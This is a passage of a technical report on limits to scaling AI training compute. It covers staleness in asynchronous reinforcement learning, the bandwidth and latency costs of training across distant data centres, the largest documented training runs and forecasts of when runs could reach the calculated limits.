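The last column uses the same assumptions as the latency limit. Each token passes through 120 layers with two multiplications each, which takes 2.2 milliseconds at 9 microseconds per multiplication. More chips can't reduce that time, but speculative decoding can, because a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass.

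Real rounds take longer than the average answer because the trainer has to wait for the slowest ones. In the training runs that Dong, Goel and Yu (2026) report in *Predicting and Controlling Staleness in Fully Asynchronous RL Training*, the longest answer in a group was typically about 1.4 times as long as the average. If the average answer is 50,000 tokens, that alone reduces the 15,500 rounds to about 11,000. The delays are worse for agents, which are models that use external tools while they work. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Heddle* that frequent tool calls produce a small number of very slow answers that delay the rest.

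### Why more chips stop helping

For every new token, a GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory, whether it is writing one answer or a hundred. Given the balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth described for the efficiency limit, an H100 needs to work on about 300 answers at once to use its full speed. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reports that for a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100, tokens per second rose almost linearly up to 128 simultaneous answers.

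The batch size was 1,024 answers. Eight GPUs can generate a whole batch at good speed, with 128 answers each. Beyond that, each additional GPU leaves fewer answers for the others, and the time per round hardly falls. Even eight GPUs aren't fully used throughout the round, because short answers finish early and leave fewer in progress.

One remedy is to start more answers than the batch needs. *APRIL* (2025) describes a system that stops generating once enough answers are complete and continues the unfinished ones in a later round. This increased generation speed by up to 44%. A newer version of the model therefore completes answers that an older version began.

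### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

In asynchronous RL, some chips generate answers continuously while others train the model on answers already generated. Neither group waits for the other, but the model trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself. The number of updates between the two versions is called staleness, or lag. To correct for staleness, most methods compare each token's probability under the new and old parameters and adjust the token's weight in the training loss accordingly, within set bounds.

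In INTELLECT-2's main run, sending out the parameters took 14 minutes, collecting enough checked answers took about 29, and training took about 21. Run one after another, these stages would take about 64 minutes per round, which allows only about 2,000 rounds in three months. Jaghouar and colleagues saved time by overlapping the stages, letting the answers lag two rounds behind. Each round had eight updates, so the answers were at least 16 updates old.

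PipelineRL goes further and changes the parameters while the generators are still writing an answer. The generators pause briefly, load the new version and continue from the same token. The beginning of an answer can therefore come from much older parameters than the end. AReaL also interrupts answers, but according to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it then recomputes the stored intermediate results with the new parameters, which takes extra time. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully asynchronous system of this kind used in training a complete language model.

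Piché and colleagues calculate the largest lag as the time to generate an answer divided by the time for one training step, rounded up. Rearranging this gives the number of updates in a run:

updates ≤ (largest tolerable lag) × T / (time per answer).

With a lag of eight updates, the example run with 500-second answers can make about 124,000 updates instead of 15,500. The model still can't learn from an answer until at least 500 seconds after starting it.

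### How much staleness is tolerable

A lag of a few updates seems to do little harm. Jaghouar and colleagues repeated a synchronous run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps, and the scores rose along the same curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare methods, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model. Maximum lags of four and eight updates worked equally well. They chose eight for their recipe, ScaleRL, and trained the model with it for 100,000 GPU-hours. The model's scores closely followed a curve fitted to the first half of the run.

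That run's 7,400 steps would have taken 52 days on 80 GPUs, the number Khatri and colleagues give for a single run. That is about ten minutes per step, while an answer of the maximum length, about 14,000 tokens, takes 140 seconds to generate at 100 tokens per second. The number of GPUs therefore probably limited the run's speed more than the delay from generating tokens one after another.

*DORA* (2026) reports that answers from parameters one version old were correct 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for answers from current parameters. The gap nearly vanished among problems of similar difficulty, because harder problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the parameters are updated. This shows that slightly older parameters give equally good answers, but it is weaker evidence that the model learns equally well from those answers.

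Larger lags can destabilize training or reduce accuracy. In the PipelineRL study, conventional RL remained stable with 32 updates per round but diverged with 64. On 128 H100s, PipelineRL learned about twice as fast as conventional RL with 32 updates, though Piché and colleagues estimated the conventional system's speed from smaller tests. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that every algorithm tested produced a less accurate 8-billion-parameter model when the number of updates per round rose from 4 to 16.

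Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and the number of updates, S, between deliveries of new parameters to the generators. The largest learning rate that didn't make training collapse was roughly proportional to 1/S. With twice as many updates, each could be only about half as large, so the model could move no further between deliveries. If this holds generally, additional stale updates, like a larger batch, would do little more than make the same movement less noisy.

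The rule may not hold for better algorithms. Song and colleagues used GRPO without special corrections for staleness, on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapse to a small class of updates that lower the probability of tokens the current model already considers much less likely than the old one did. With looser bounds on the corrections, a model learned well at first even from very stale answers, so they still contained useful information. But more lag would eventually stop saving time, because according to *ReFlow* (2026), the gain in speed diminishes quickly once generation and training mostly overlap.

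### Staleness in larger clusters

Dong and colleagues derived a formula for the average lag. If the trainer is faster than the generators, it is

lag = (C × M) / B + ρ,

where C is the number of answers in progress, B the number of answers per update, M the length of the longest answer in a group relative to the average, and ρ the speed of the generators relative to the trainer. The first term is the lag that builds up while the model writes an answer, and the second is the lag from waiting for the trainer. The average length of the answers cancels out, because longer answers also make updates less frequent.

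The formula and a variant for slower trainers predicted the lag to within 0.3 updates in six runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, where the measured lag ranged from 1.3 to 3.6 updates. A separate comparison kept 120 answers in progress and varied the batch size. For the smallest batch, the formula predicted a lag of 3.4 updates, somewhat above the measured value.

| Answers per update | Average lag | Time per update |
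|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.0 | 72 seconds |
| 120 | 1.9 | 137 seconds |
| 240 | 1.3 | 270 seconds |

The formula also implies a limit on the useful size of a cluster. Suppose the average lag may not exceed eight, the batch has 768 answers as in most of the ScaleRL experiments, M is 1.4 and ρ is 0.9. Then at most about 3,900 answers can be in progress, enough for 30 H100s with 128 answers each. A cluster ten times as large would need a batch ten times as large to keep the same lag. Another option is to discard the stalest answers. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that a selective version of this improved results in mathematics and kept most of the time saved by asynchronous training.

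Larger batches therefore matter as much in RL as in pretraining, but there is less evidence on how large they can usefully be. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches slowed learning at first but led to better final results.

### The share of compute spent on reinforcement learning

Public figures on RL compute are incomplete. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from its reasoning model o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Starting from R1-Zero's ratio and keeping the same base model, a tenfold increase in RL compute would bring RL to 27% of the combined total, and a 27-fold increase would make it equal to pretraining.

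Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has said that its model Composer 1.5 took more compute for RL than for pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's marketing blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). The post concludes that the same is true of the leading laboratories, but one company's model is not enough to establish this. Epoch AI considers the data on RL scaling thin and thinks RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The available evidence best suggests that RL has grown from a few per cent to a substantial share of frontier training, but whether it is now more than half is unknown.

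RL's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 5–20% for RL and 15–35% for pretraining, because generation uses chips less efficiently. RL's share of GPU-hours is therefore probably larger than its share of FLOP. Generation's share of RL depends on the unit too. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6, so a run that trains on every answer once would use a quarter of its operations for generation. Yet in the ScaleRL experiments with 80 GPUs, 64 of them generated answers. In INTELLECT-2, generation took about four times as many operations as training. The team kept generating answers until it had enough problems with both right and wrong ones.

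### How far the pretraining limits apply

The chips that train the model still run forward and backward passes, so both pretraining limits apply to them. But the minimum of 4.3 milliseconds per gradient step hardly matters when an answer takes 500 seconds to generate. Even with a lag of eight, each update would have about 60 seconds. Extending the run doesn't help much. Epoch AI considers training runs longer than nine months uneconomic. Nine months would allow about 47,000 sequential rounds, but pretraining has to fit into the same period.

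The efficiency limit also applies poorly to the chips that generate answers. These chips exchange no gradients, and if a copy of the model fits in one rack, its internal traffic never has to cross the slower links between racks. Developers can add copies until there is one for each answer.

The number of rounds doesn't set a maximum in FLOP, because each round can contain any number of answers. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, using 1.9e28 FLOP, the efficiency limit for H100s, on RL for the same 12.6-trillion-parameter model would allow about 190 trillion tokens. Divided among 15,500 rounds, that is 12 billion tokens, or about 240,000 answers, per round. INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 answers per round, and most ScaleRL experiments used 768 per update. If additional answers stop being useful well below 240,000 per round, the limit on sequential rounds will constrain RL at a smaller scale than the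 efficiency limit constrains pretraining.

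## Training one model across several sites: calculations and trials

Chips that only generate answers for reinforcement learning can be almost anywhere. Pretraining is harder to spread out, since every site has to contribute to every gradient step. Developers are interested in splitting pretraining across sites mainly because few places can supply enough electricity and land for the largest clusters.

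### What distance does to a gradient step

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in optical fibre, so a message between sites 1,000 km apart takes at least 5 milliseconds each way. How much this delay matters depends on how many messages have to follow one another within a training step.

The delay between sites is too long for tensor parallelism. The worked example for the latency limit has 480 sequential multiplications per step, each followed by an exchange. If every exchange took a round trip of 10 milliseconds instead of a few microseconds, a step would take at least 4.8 seconds. The latency limit would fall to about 1.3e25 FLOP, which is less than the largest known training run in 2024. Expert parallelism has the same problem because tokens travel between chips in every layer. Chips that share a layer therefore have to be at one site.

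Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, and most of it can overlap with the backward pass. But the backward pass ends with the first layer, and the next forward pass starts with it, so the chips have to wait at least until the sites have added up that layer's gradients. This takes about one round trip, because the gradients travel to the place where they are added and the totals travel back. (Two sites can halve the delay by sending each other their whole gradients.)

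The time available for a step is T × B / (20 × N), where T is the length of the run, B is the batch size in tokens and N is the number of parameters. For a three-month run of 1e28 FLOP, that is about 1.0 second if the batch grows to 24 million tokens, as in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline rule, and 0.17 seconds if it stays at 4 million. A round trip of 10 milliseconds adds 1% to the longer step and 6% to the shorter one. Larger runs have shorter steps, and eventually the round trip takes as long as the whole step. The table shows when this happens.

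| Distance | Round trip | Run size with 4 million tokens per batch | Run size with the baseline batch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 millisecond | 3e32 FLOP | 1e37 FLOP |
| 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds | 3e30 FLOP | 1e34 FLOP |
| 2,400 km | 24 milliseconds | 5e29 FLOP | 8e32 FLOP |
| 4,500 km | 43 milliseconds | 1.6e29 FLOP | 1.4e32 FLOP |

Some of these runs are impossible even at a single site because they exceed the latency limit. A developer would notice the delay in much smaller runs. At 1,000 km, the round trip reaches a tenth of the step time at about 3e28 FLOP with the fixed batch and 1e31 FLOP with the growing one.

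The last row gives the distance between the coasts of the United States. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) calculated a delay of 43 milliseconds for this distance and concluded that such a delay would be hard to overcome in standard synchronous training. For a run of 1e28 FLOP, that is true only with small batches, because the delay would add 25% to a step of 0.17 seconds but only 4% to a step of one second.

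Bandwidth is a problem at any distance. A compute-optimal run of 1e28 FLOP trains a model with about 9 trillion parameters, whose gradients total 146 terabits at 16 bits each. In an all-reduce among many sites, each site receives nearly twice that. Even if the exchange took the whole one-second step, each site would need to receive about 300 terabits per second. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the step would be shorter and each site would need to receive 1,700 terabits per second.

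The required bandwidth also rises quickly with the size of the run, because the gradients get larger while the steps get shorter. If the batch size is fixed, the required bandwidth is proportional to the run's FLOP. Under the baseline batch rule, a run with ten times the FLOP needs almost seven times the bandwidth.

DiLoCo and similar methods avoid most of this traffic by exchanging parameters only occasionally, but they can reduce the quality of the model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained on three supercomputers. Communication overhead was only 6% when copies of the model exchanged parameters every 1,000 steps, but the three-site run ended with a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training at one site.

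### A design for 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) contains a detailed plan for synchronous training over long distances. The plan uses 10 gigawatts of power, enough for about 51,000 GB200 racks with 3.7 million GPUs. The racks would stand next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The GPUs could complete a run of 5e28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% of peak speed.

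The model in this example is sparse. It has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Every site holds at least one complete copy and processes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing power. At Falcon's 20 bytes per parameter, a copy takes up 1,440 terabytes, or the memory of roughly 100 racks. Even the smallest site has enough room, with about 1,530 racks.

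A cable 4,800 km long connects the sites in a ring. At each gradient step, the sites exchange gradients as follows.

1. Each site adds up the gradients from its own share of the batch.
2. The sites divide the gradient into 23 pieces, so that all links are busy at the same time.
3. For each piece, partial sums travel around the ring in both directions and meet at a site halfway.
4. That site calculates the total and sends it back in both directions.

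A piece of the gradient travels at most halfway around the ring and back, which takes 24 milliseconds. The switches add about 28 microseconds per site, or less than a millisecond in all. Each link has to carry the whole gradient, about 1.1 petabits, once in each direction. At 6 petabits per second, that takes about 190 milliseconds, so the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

Epoch AI assumed a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Even if the GPUs did nothing during the exchange, the run would take only about 5% longer. In practice, some of the exchange could overlap with the backward pass.

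The favourable result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from the square-root law of Bergsma and colleagues. For comparison, the largest batch used to train DeepSeek-V3 was 63 million tokens. The table shows the same run and network with other batch sizes.

| Basis for the batch size | Batch | Time per step | Time added by the exchange, without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
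| Epoch AI's extrapolation | 1.1 billion tokens | 4.8 seconds | 5% |
| Law of Zhang and colleagues | 276 million tokens | 1.2 seconds | 18% |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule for sparse models | 132 million tokens | 0.57 seconds | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 million tokens | 0.27 seconds | 81% |

The plan uses 500 tokens per active parameter, 25 times the Chinchilla ratio, which gives the sites more arithmetic to do for each gradient they exchange. Using a sparse model has the opposite effect, because the sites exchange gradients for all 72 trillion parameters even though each token uses only an eighteenth of them.

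More bandwidth would make smaller batches feasible, and it would cost little compared with the data centres. Per kilometre, laying the cable underground would cost about $53,000, and the fibre for 6 petabits per second would add about $6,700. The cable would cost about $290 million in total and the switches another $120 million. Together, that is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, excluding $150 billion for the racks. Doubling the bandwidth would shorten the exchange to about 0.12 seconds and add only roughly $150 million, because it would need no new trenches.

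Bandwidth between sites can't increase indefinitely, because the gradients also have to get in and out of the racks. The racks at the smallest site have a combined network bandwidth of about 44 petabits per second, which is shared by two links to neighbouring sites and all traffic between racks.

Epoch AI also discusses practical objections. Long links can fail, and saving and restarting a run is more complicated across 23 sites. A cable through several states needs many permits, and each site needs its own workers and materials. A new training method might also require more communication than the links can carry, whereas any method that works across several sites would also work on a single large cluster. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to connect distant ones only when they run out of alternatives.

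The plan also doesn't test the assumptions behind the efficiency limit, because it takes for granted that each site can train efficiently on its own. A run of 5e28 FLOP is above that limit for H100s but below the limit of 1e29 to 2e29 FLOP calculated for dense models on GB200 racks.

### Splitting the layers between sites

A developer could put the first half of a model's layers at one site and the second half at another. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of pipeline with data parallelism, in which every site has a full copy of the model, and found that the pipeline was generally better for connecting data centres.

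The main reason to split a pipeline across sites is that it can need less bandwidth than data parallelism. A link between two pipeline stages carries d_model numbers per token in each direction, or B × d_model numbers per step for a batch of B tokens. With data parallelism, a link carries N numbers in each direction per step, where N is the number of parameters. The pipeline carries less traffic if the batch is smaller than N / d_model tokens. This threshold is about 25 million tokens for Llama 3 405B and 96 million for DeepSeek-V3, which has many more parameters for its width because it is sparse. For a dense model trained with 1e28 FLOP, the threshold is about 94 million tokens if the model has 120 layers. With a batch of 24 million tokens, a pipeline for this model would need a quarter of the bandwidth of data parallelism.

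The disadvantage is that every micro-batch has to cross the distance twice, once forward and once back. In common schedules, each stage alternates between forward and backward passes in a fixed order, so a late micro-batch delays those behind it, and the total delay grows in proportion to the number of micro-batches. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates a new order for each network, based on the delay, the bandwidth and the available memory. The new order lets a stage work on other micro-batches while it waits.

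In a simulation of training Llama 3 405B at two sites, delays of 4 to 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each pipeline stage needed about 109 milliseconds for the forward pass of a single micro-batch. Bandwidth mattered much more. With a link of 4 gigabytes per second, the pipeline was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism. At 64 gigabytes per second, the pipeline was 1.3 times slower than training at a single site. Above about 1,000 gigabytes per second, the pipeline and data parallelism were about equally fast.

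Unlike Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulator, which looks for the largest feasible run, this one calculates how long a gradient step takes for a given model. Its finding about delays also depends on stages taking a long time. In much larger runs, each micro-batch takes much less time (about 104 microseconds per multiplication in the H100 example), so many more micro-batches would have to be under way to fill a delay of several milliseconds. Whether there are enough again depends on the batch size.

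Chen and colleagues also tested their schedules on real chips in one supercomputer, with artificial delays added. The model's layers were the same size as those of Llama 3 70B. The new schedules reduced the time per step by up to 33.6% compared with existing schedules. When the delay was long but bandwidth was sufficient, using a larger batch and more memory reduced the time per micro-batch to 0.115 seconds, about the same as without delay. When bandwidth was also scarce, the best time was 0.145 seconds.

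*Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC* (2026) reports a small trial in which GPUs at distant sites, with tens of milliseconds of network latency between them, trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model. Plans that combined a pipeline with splitting each layer across GPUs were consistently the fastest. On GPUs in a single machine, simpler methods such as data parallelism were faster.

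### Trials and production runs

Nvidia ran the largest long-distance trial with published measurements. It trained Nemotron-4 340B on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then repeated the test with the GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The two-site run reached over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilization fell from 51% to 49%.

Each site first added up its own gradients and divided the sums among its GPUs. Each GPU then exchanged only its share with the other site, so no data crossed the long link twice. The software also split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were still calculating.

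The round trip took 21 milliseconds, twice the minimum for 1,000 km, probably because the cable took a longer route and the network equipment added some delay. To get the delays in the first table, real sites may therefore have to be about half as far apart as it lists.

The test is good evidence that distance alone does little harm, but its conditions were far from those of a run at 1e28 FLOP. If the GPUs were H100s and the batch had 4 million tokens, a step took about 5.5 seconds, so 21 milliseconds was only 0.4% of it. The 16-bit gradients totaled 5.4 terabits, which a link of about 1 terabit per second could have sent during the step. A run of 1e28 FLOP would have 27 times as many parameters and, with the baseline batch, about a fifth of the time per step.

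*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time, on groups of TPUs in several data centres. Google used model parallelism within each group and data parallelism between groups. According to the report, the network's latency and bandwidth were sufficient for synchronous training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with groups of 8,960 newer chips. When part of a group failed, training continued on the remaining chips at about 97% of the normal speed.

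Neither report gives the distances between sites. Epoch AI suspects that the chips for Gemini 2.5 were in two to four buildings close together, perhaps on one campus in Ohio. Patel and colleagues describe a group of Google sites about 25 to 80 km apart in Iowa and Nebraska. Even at 80 km, light makes the round trip in less than a millisecond, so these runs provide little evidence about training across a continent.

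OpenAI has given even less detail. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said of GPT-4.5 that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company had to use "multicluster training". He didn't say whether the clusters were in the same building or in different states. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, transcribes his remarks.

Above a certain size, a training run has to use several buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a network for more than 100,000 GPUs in neighbouring buildings. Each copy of the model stays within one building or part of it, and only the gradient exchange between copies crosses between buildings.

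Microsoft is preparing to train models across much longer distances. It has connected data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fibre will let several sites work on one training job, and that the company is spreading out its sites because of the availability of land and power. In the same announcement, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that Microsoft's scale now requires training across several regions, and that others haven't run into the problem because they haven't reached that scale. The announcement doesn't name any model that Microsoft or OpenAI has trained this way.

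Google Cloud similarly says it can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips within one data centre and more than a million across several sites. Reaching a million would take at least eight data centres of that size. Google's claim is again about the network's capacity, not a completed training run.

The public record shows synchronous training across several buildings for some of the largest models, but its only long-distance example is a test with 3,072 GPUs. Developers have commercial reasons not to publish such details, so they may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

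### Effect on the efficiency and latency limits

Using several sites eases the limits on power and space at any one location, but it does not raise the efficiency limit or the latency limit.

The efficiency limit depends mainly on the traffic between chips that share a matrix. These chips have to stay at the same site, so using several sites doesn't change the smallest efficient piece of work. In the H100 example, the batch is large enough for only 34 copies of the model, with about 72,000 GPUs each, even if every copy is at a different site.

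Distance between sites can lower the limit if the batch is small. The H100 run would need about 58 milliseconds to exchange its gradients over Epoch AI's 23-site network. With 27 million tokens per batch, a step takes about 0.83 seconds, so the exchange would reduce utilization to 93% if it didn't overlap with arithmetic. With 4 million tokens, a step takes 0.125 seconds and utilization would fall to 68%. The exchange alone would then reduce utilization to 80% at about 9e27 FLOP, less than half the published limit.

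The advantage of several sites is clearer for GB200 racks. A run at their bandwidth limit of 2.2e29 FLOP would use about 153,000 racks, which need 30 gigawatts by Epoch AI's figure of 196 kilowatts per rack. Each of the 32 copies would need a little under 1 gigawatt, so no site would have to be larger than that, but the links between sites would have to be faster than in the 23-site plan. There, the exchange would take about 0.14 seconds, compared with a step of 0.37 seconds under the baseline batch rule.

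The latency limit falls with distance, because every step now includes at least one round trip between sites. If r is the duration of the round trip, the minimum becomes

time per step ≥ 4 × L × t + r.

The same minimum applies if the sites form a pipeline, because each batch has to cross the distance once forward and once back. The table shows the resulting limits for a three-month run, assuming unlimited bandwidth between sites.

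| Distance | Limit with 4 million tokens and 120 layers | Limit if batch and depth grow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1.6e31 FLOP | 7e31 FLOP |
| 100 km | 1.1e31 FLOP | 7e31 FLOP |
| 1,000 km | 1.5e30 FLOP | 5e31 FLOP |
| 2,400 km | 4e29 FLOP | 3e31 FLOP |
| 4,500 km | 1.3e29 FLOP | 2e31 FLOP |

In the middle column, a step at a single site takes 4.3 milliseconds, so adding a 10-millisecond round trip more than triples the step time. In the last column, the model has over 1,300 layers at the single-site limit, and a step at a single site takes about 50 milliseconds. Adding a round trip across the United States less than doubles that time.

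Cables within a site still need to be short, because the delay between chips that share a matrix recurs hundreds or thousands of times per step. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light a key bottleneck and explains that the company's new data centres have two storeys to shorten the cables between racks.

Bandwidth between sites would become a problem well before these latency limits. A model at the single-site limit of 7e31 FLOP would have about 760 trillion parameters and 12 petabits of gradients. Sending those gradients within a 50-millisecond step would require each link to carry about 240 petabits per second, 40 times as much as in Epoch AI's plan.

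## How close current runs are, and what the limits mean for compute forecasts

No known training run comes close to either limit. The largest with a public estimate is Grok 4's, which xAI released in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5e26 FLOP, which is a fortieth of the efficiency limit for H100s (2e28 FLOP) and a forty-thousandth of the latency limit (2e31 FLOP).

### The largest documented runs

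The table combines figures from several Epoch AI publications. Utilization is each run's compute divided by what its chips could have done at their 16-bit peak speed.

| Model | Compute | Chips | Duration | Average utilization | Share of the 2e28 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2e25 FLOP | 25,000 A100s | about 100 days (rumoured) | 30% | 1/1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4e25 FLOP | 16,000 H100s | 72 days | 40% | 1/500 |
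| Grok 3 | over 1e26 FLOP | cluster of over 100,000 H100s | | | over 1/200 |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 FLOP | | | | 1/40 |

Llama's utilization figure is more reliable than GPT-4's, because Llama's compute also follows from its number of parameters and tokens. GPT-4's compute estimate may itself have been calculated from the number of chips and an assumed utilization, in which case the 30% would be circular.

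Batch sizes vary more than differences in training compute would suggest. Falcon's batch was 4.2 million tokens, and GPT-4's reportedly reached 60 million. DeepSeek-V3's reached 63 million, although it was trained with only on the order of 1e24 FLOP. The use of 60-million-token batches doesn't prove that they are efficient. If they are, and depth grows as N^0.27, the closed form gives an efficiency limit for H100s of about 2e29 FLOP instead of 2e28.

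No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has a larger compute estimate than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's list, but these companies may have trained one that used more. For several models, Epoch AI found too little published information to estimate compute directly, so it used benchmark scores to look for models that might have passed 1e25 FLOP. Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP is therefore a lower bound on the largest run so far.

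Developers may also have had reasons not to attempt larger runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they put a lot of compute into experiments to find the best training recipe before committing to a long run. Grok 4's developers used more pretraining data than anyone before them, but evaluators didn't find the model much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

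### What utilization can reveal

A current training run can have low utilization even when it is far below the limit. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, reports an average utilization of 21% in pretraining on A100s, with peaks of 31%. The average fell to 14% and 8% in two later stages with longer texts. The whole training took 5.7e22 FLOP, about 350,000 times less than the efficiency limit, so something else must have caused the low utilization, for example the software or the layout of the model.

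High utilization is equally weak evidence that the limit is far away. In the closed form, chips work at nearly full speed until their share of each multiplication becomes too small, so a run with half the critical number of GPUs can have much the same utilization as a run with a hundredth of the critical number.

The number of GPUs is a better measure of how close current runs are to the limit, because the closed-form expression for the largest efficient cluster also applies to smaller models. For a model with 405 billion parameters, about 120 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, the expression gives about 8,200 nodes, or 65,000 H100s. With a batch of 60 million tokens, it gives almost a million H100s. Meta could therefore have used between 4 and 60 times as many GPUs as its 16,000 before data movement started to leave H100s idle.

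A developer could test this prediction on an existing cluster such as xAI's Colossus, which has had over 100,000 H100s since the training of Grok 3. The developer could train a model of Llama's size, keep the batch at 4 million tokens and add GPUs until utilization starts to fall. The published limit would be too high if utilization fell well before 65,000 GPUs even with the best layout, and too low if it held up well beyond that number. The test would check the formula's treatment of bandwidth, but not the assumptions about how batch size and depth grow in larger models.

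### The 2024 prediction and the dates it implies

In 2024, Epoch AI predicted that training runs would grow four- to fivefold a year from 5e25 FLOP and reach 2e28 FLOP in about three years. But that 400-fold increase would take 3.7 years at fivefold growth and 4.3 years at fourfold growth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph predicted 1e28 FLOP in three years and 1e31 FLOP in seven, assuming 4.2-fold annual growth, but reaching those levels from 5e25 FLOP would take 3.7 and 8.5 years.

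Most of the difference disappears if growth is counted from the release of the model with the largest training run rather than from the study's publication. That model was probably Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. At fivefold growth a year from that date, training runs would reach 2e28 FLOP in autumn 2027, about three years after the prediction was made.

Grok 4 was on this trend. Its training used ten times as much compute as the previous record, set about a year and a half earlier, or growth of a little over fourfold a year. At the trend's pace, a run of about 3e27 to 4e27 FLOP would be expected by October 2026, but none is publicly known. The prediction will remain unresolved until developers disclose more or autumn 2027 passes.

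There are several plausible growth rates for the years ahead:

- **Fivefold a year** is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold.
- **3.5-fold** comes from a regression through twelve models from 2012 to 2026 in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). Growth would also fall to about this rate if the length of runs, which has increased 1.4-fold a year, stopped increasing and everything else continued at the fivefold pace.
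- **2.5-fold** is the growth in computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever.

The next table starts from 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025.

| Growth per year | 2e28 FLOP | 2e29 FLOP | 2e31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | late 2027 | early 2029 | early 2032 |
| 4-fold | early 2028 | late 2029 | early 2033 |
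| 3.5-fold | mid-2028 | spring 2030 | end of 2033 |
| 2.5-fold | mid-2029 | early 2032 | early 2037 |

If the largest run in October 2026 is still 5e26 FLOP and growth resumes from there, every date moves back by about 15 months.

The first column matters less than it did in 2024, because a developer in 2028 is very unlikely to build its largest cluster from H100s. The second column is close to the limit calculated for GB200 racks, and newer racks have a higher limit. At fourfold annual growth, it would take until about 2031 for runs to reach the 2.6e30 FLOP limit calculated for GB300 and Vera Rubin racks.

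The dates in the last column are unrealistic at the higher growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, which grows 2.3-fold a year. If runs grow four- to fivefold a year and last as long as they do now, their share roughly doubles every year. A run of 2e31 FLOP in 2032 or 2033 would then need two to four times as many AI chips as would be in operation. Unless the supply of chips grows much faster, runs will reach the latency limit later than those dates.

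*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* extends the trend to 2035 in three scenarios, with runs of 2.5e31, 1.3e32 and 3e35 FLOP. These correspond to annual growth of about 3.5-fold, 4.2-fold and tenfold. The paper attributes the growth partly to a larger energy supply and partly to more computation per unit of energy. Having enough energy for such a run doesn't guarantee that a developer could finish it in three months. The smallest run exceeds the latency limit in the worked example but is below the limit of 7e31 FLOP that applies when batch size and depth grow with compute. The middle run would need larger batches, shorter delays or more time, and the largest would need batch size to grow about as fast as DeepSeek's exponent implies.

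### Power, chips, data and money

Electric power currently limits training runs to well below the size at which data movement would. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so the 2.5 million H100s in a run at the efficiency limit would need about 4.2 gigawatts. Today's largest AI data centres have almost one gigawatt. One gigawatt can power about 5,100 GB200 racks, which could complete a run of about 3e27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilization. The limit calculated for these racks is 30 to 75 times higher.

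Epoch AI's 2030 study compared the constraints that might limit training runs at the end of the decade. The ranges in the table cover runs of two to nine months.

| Constraint | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power at several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
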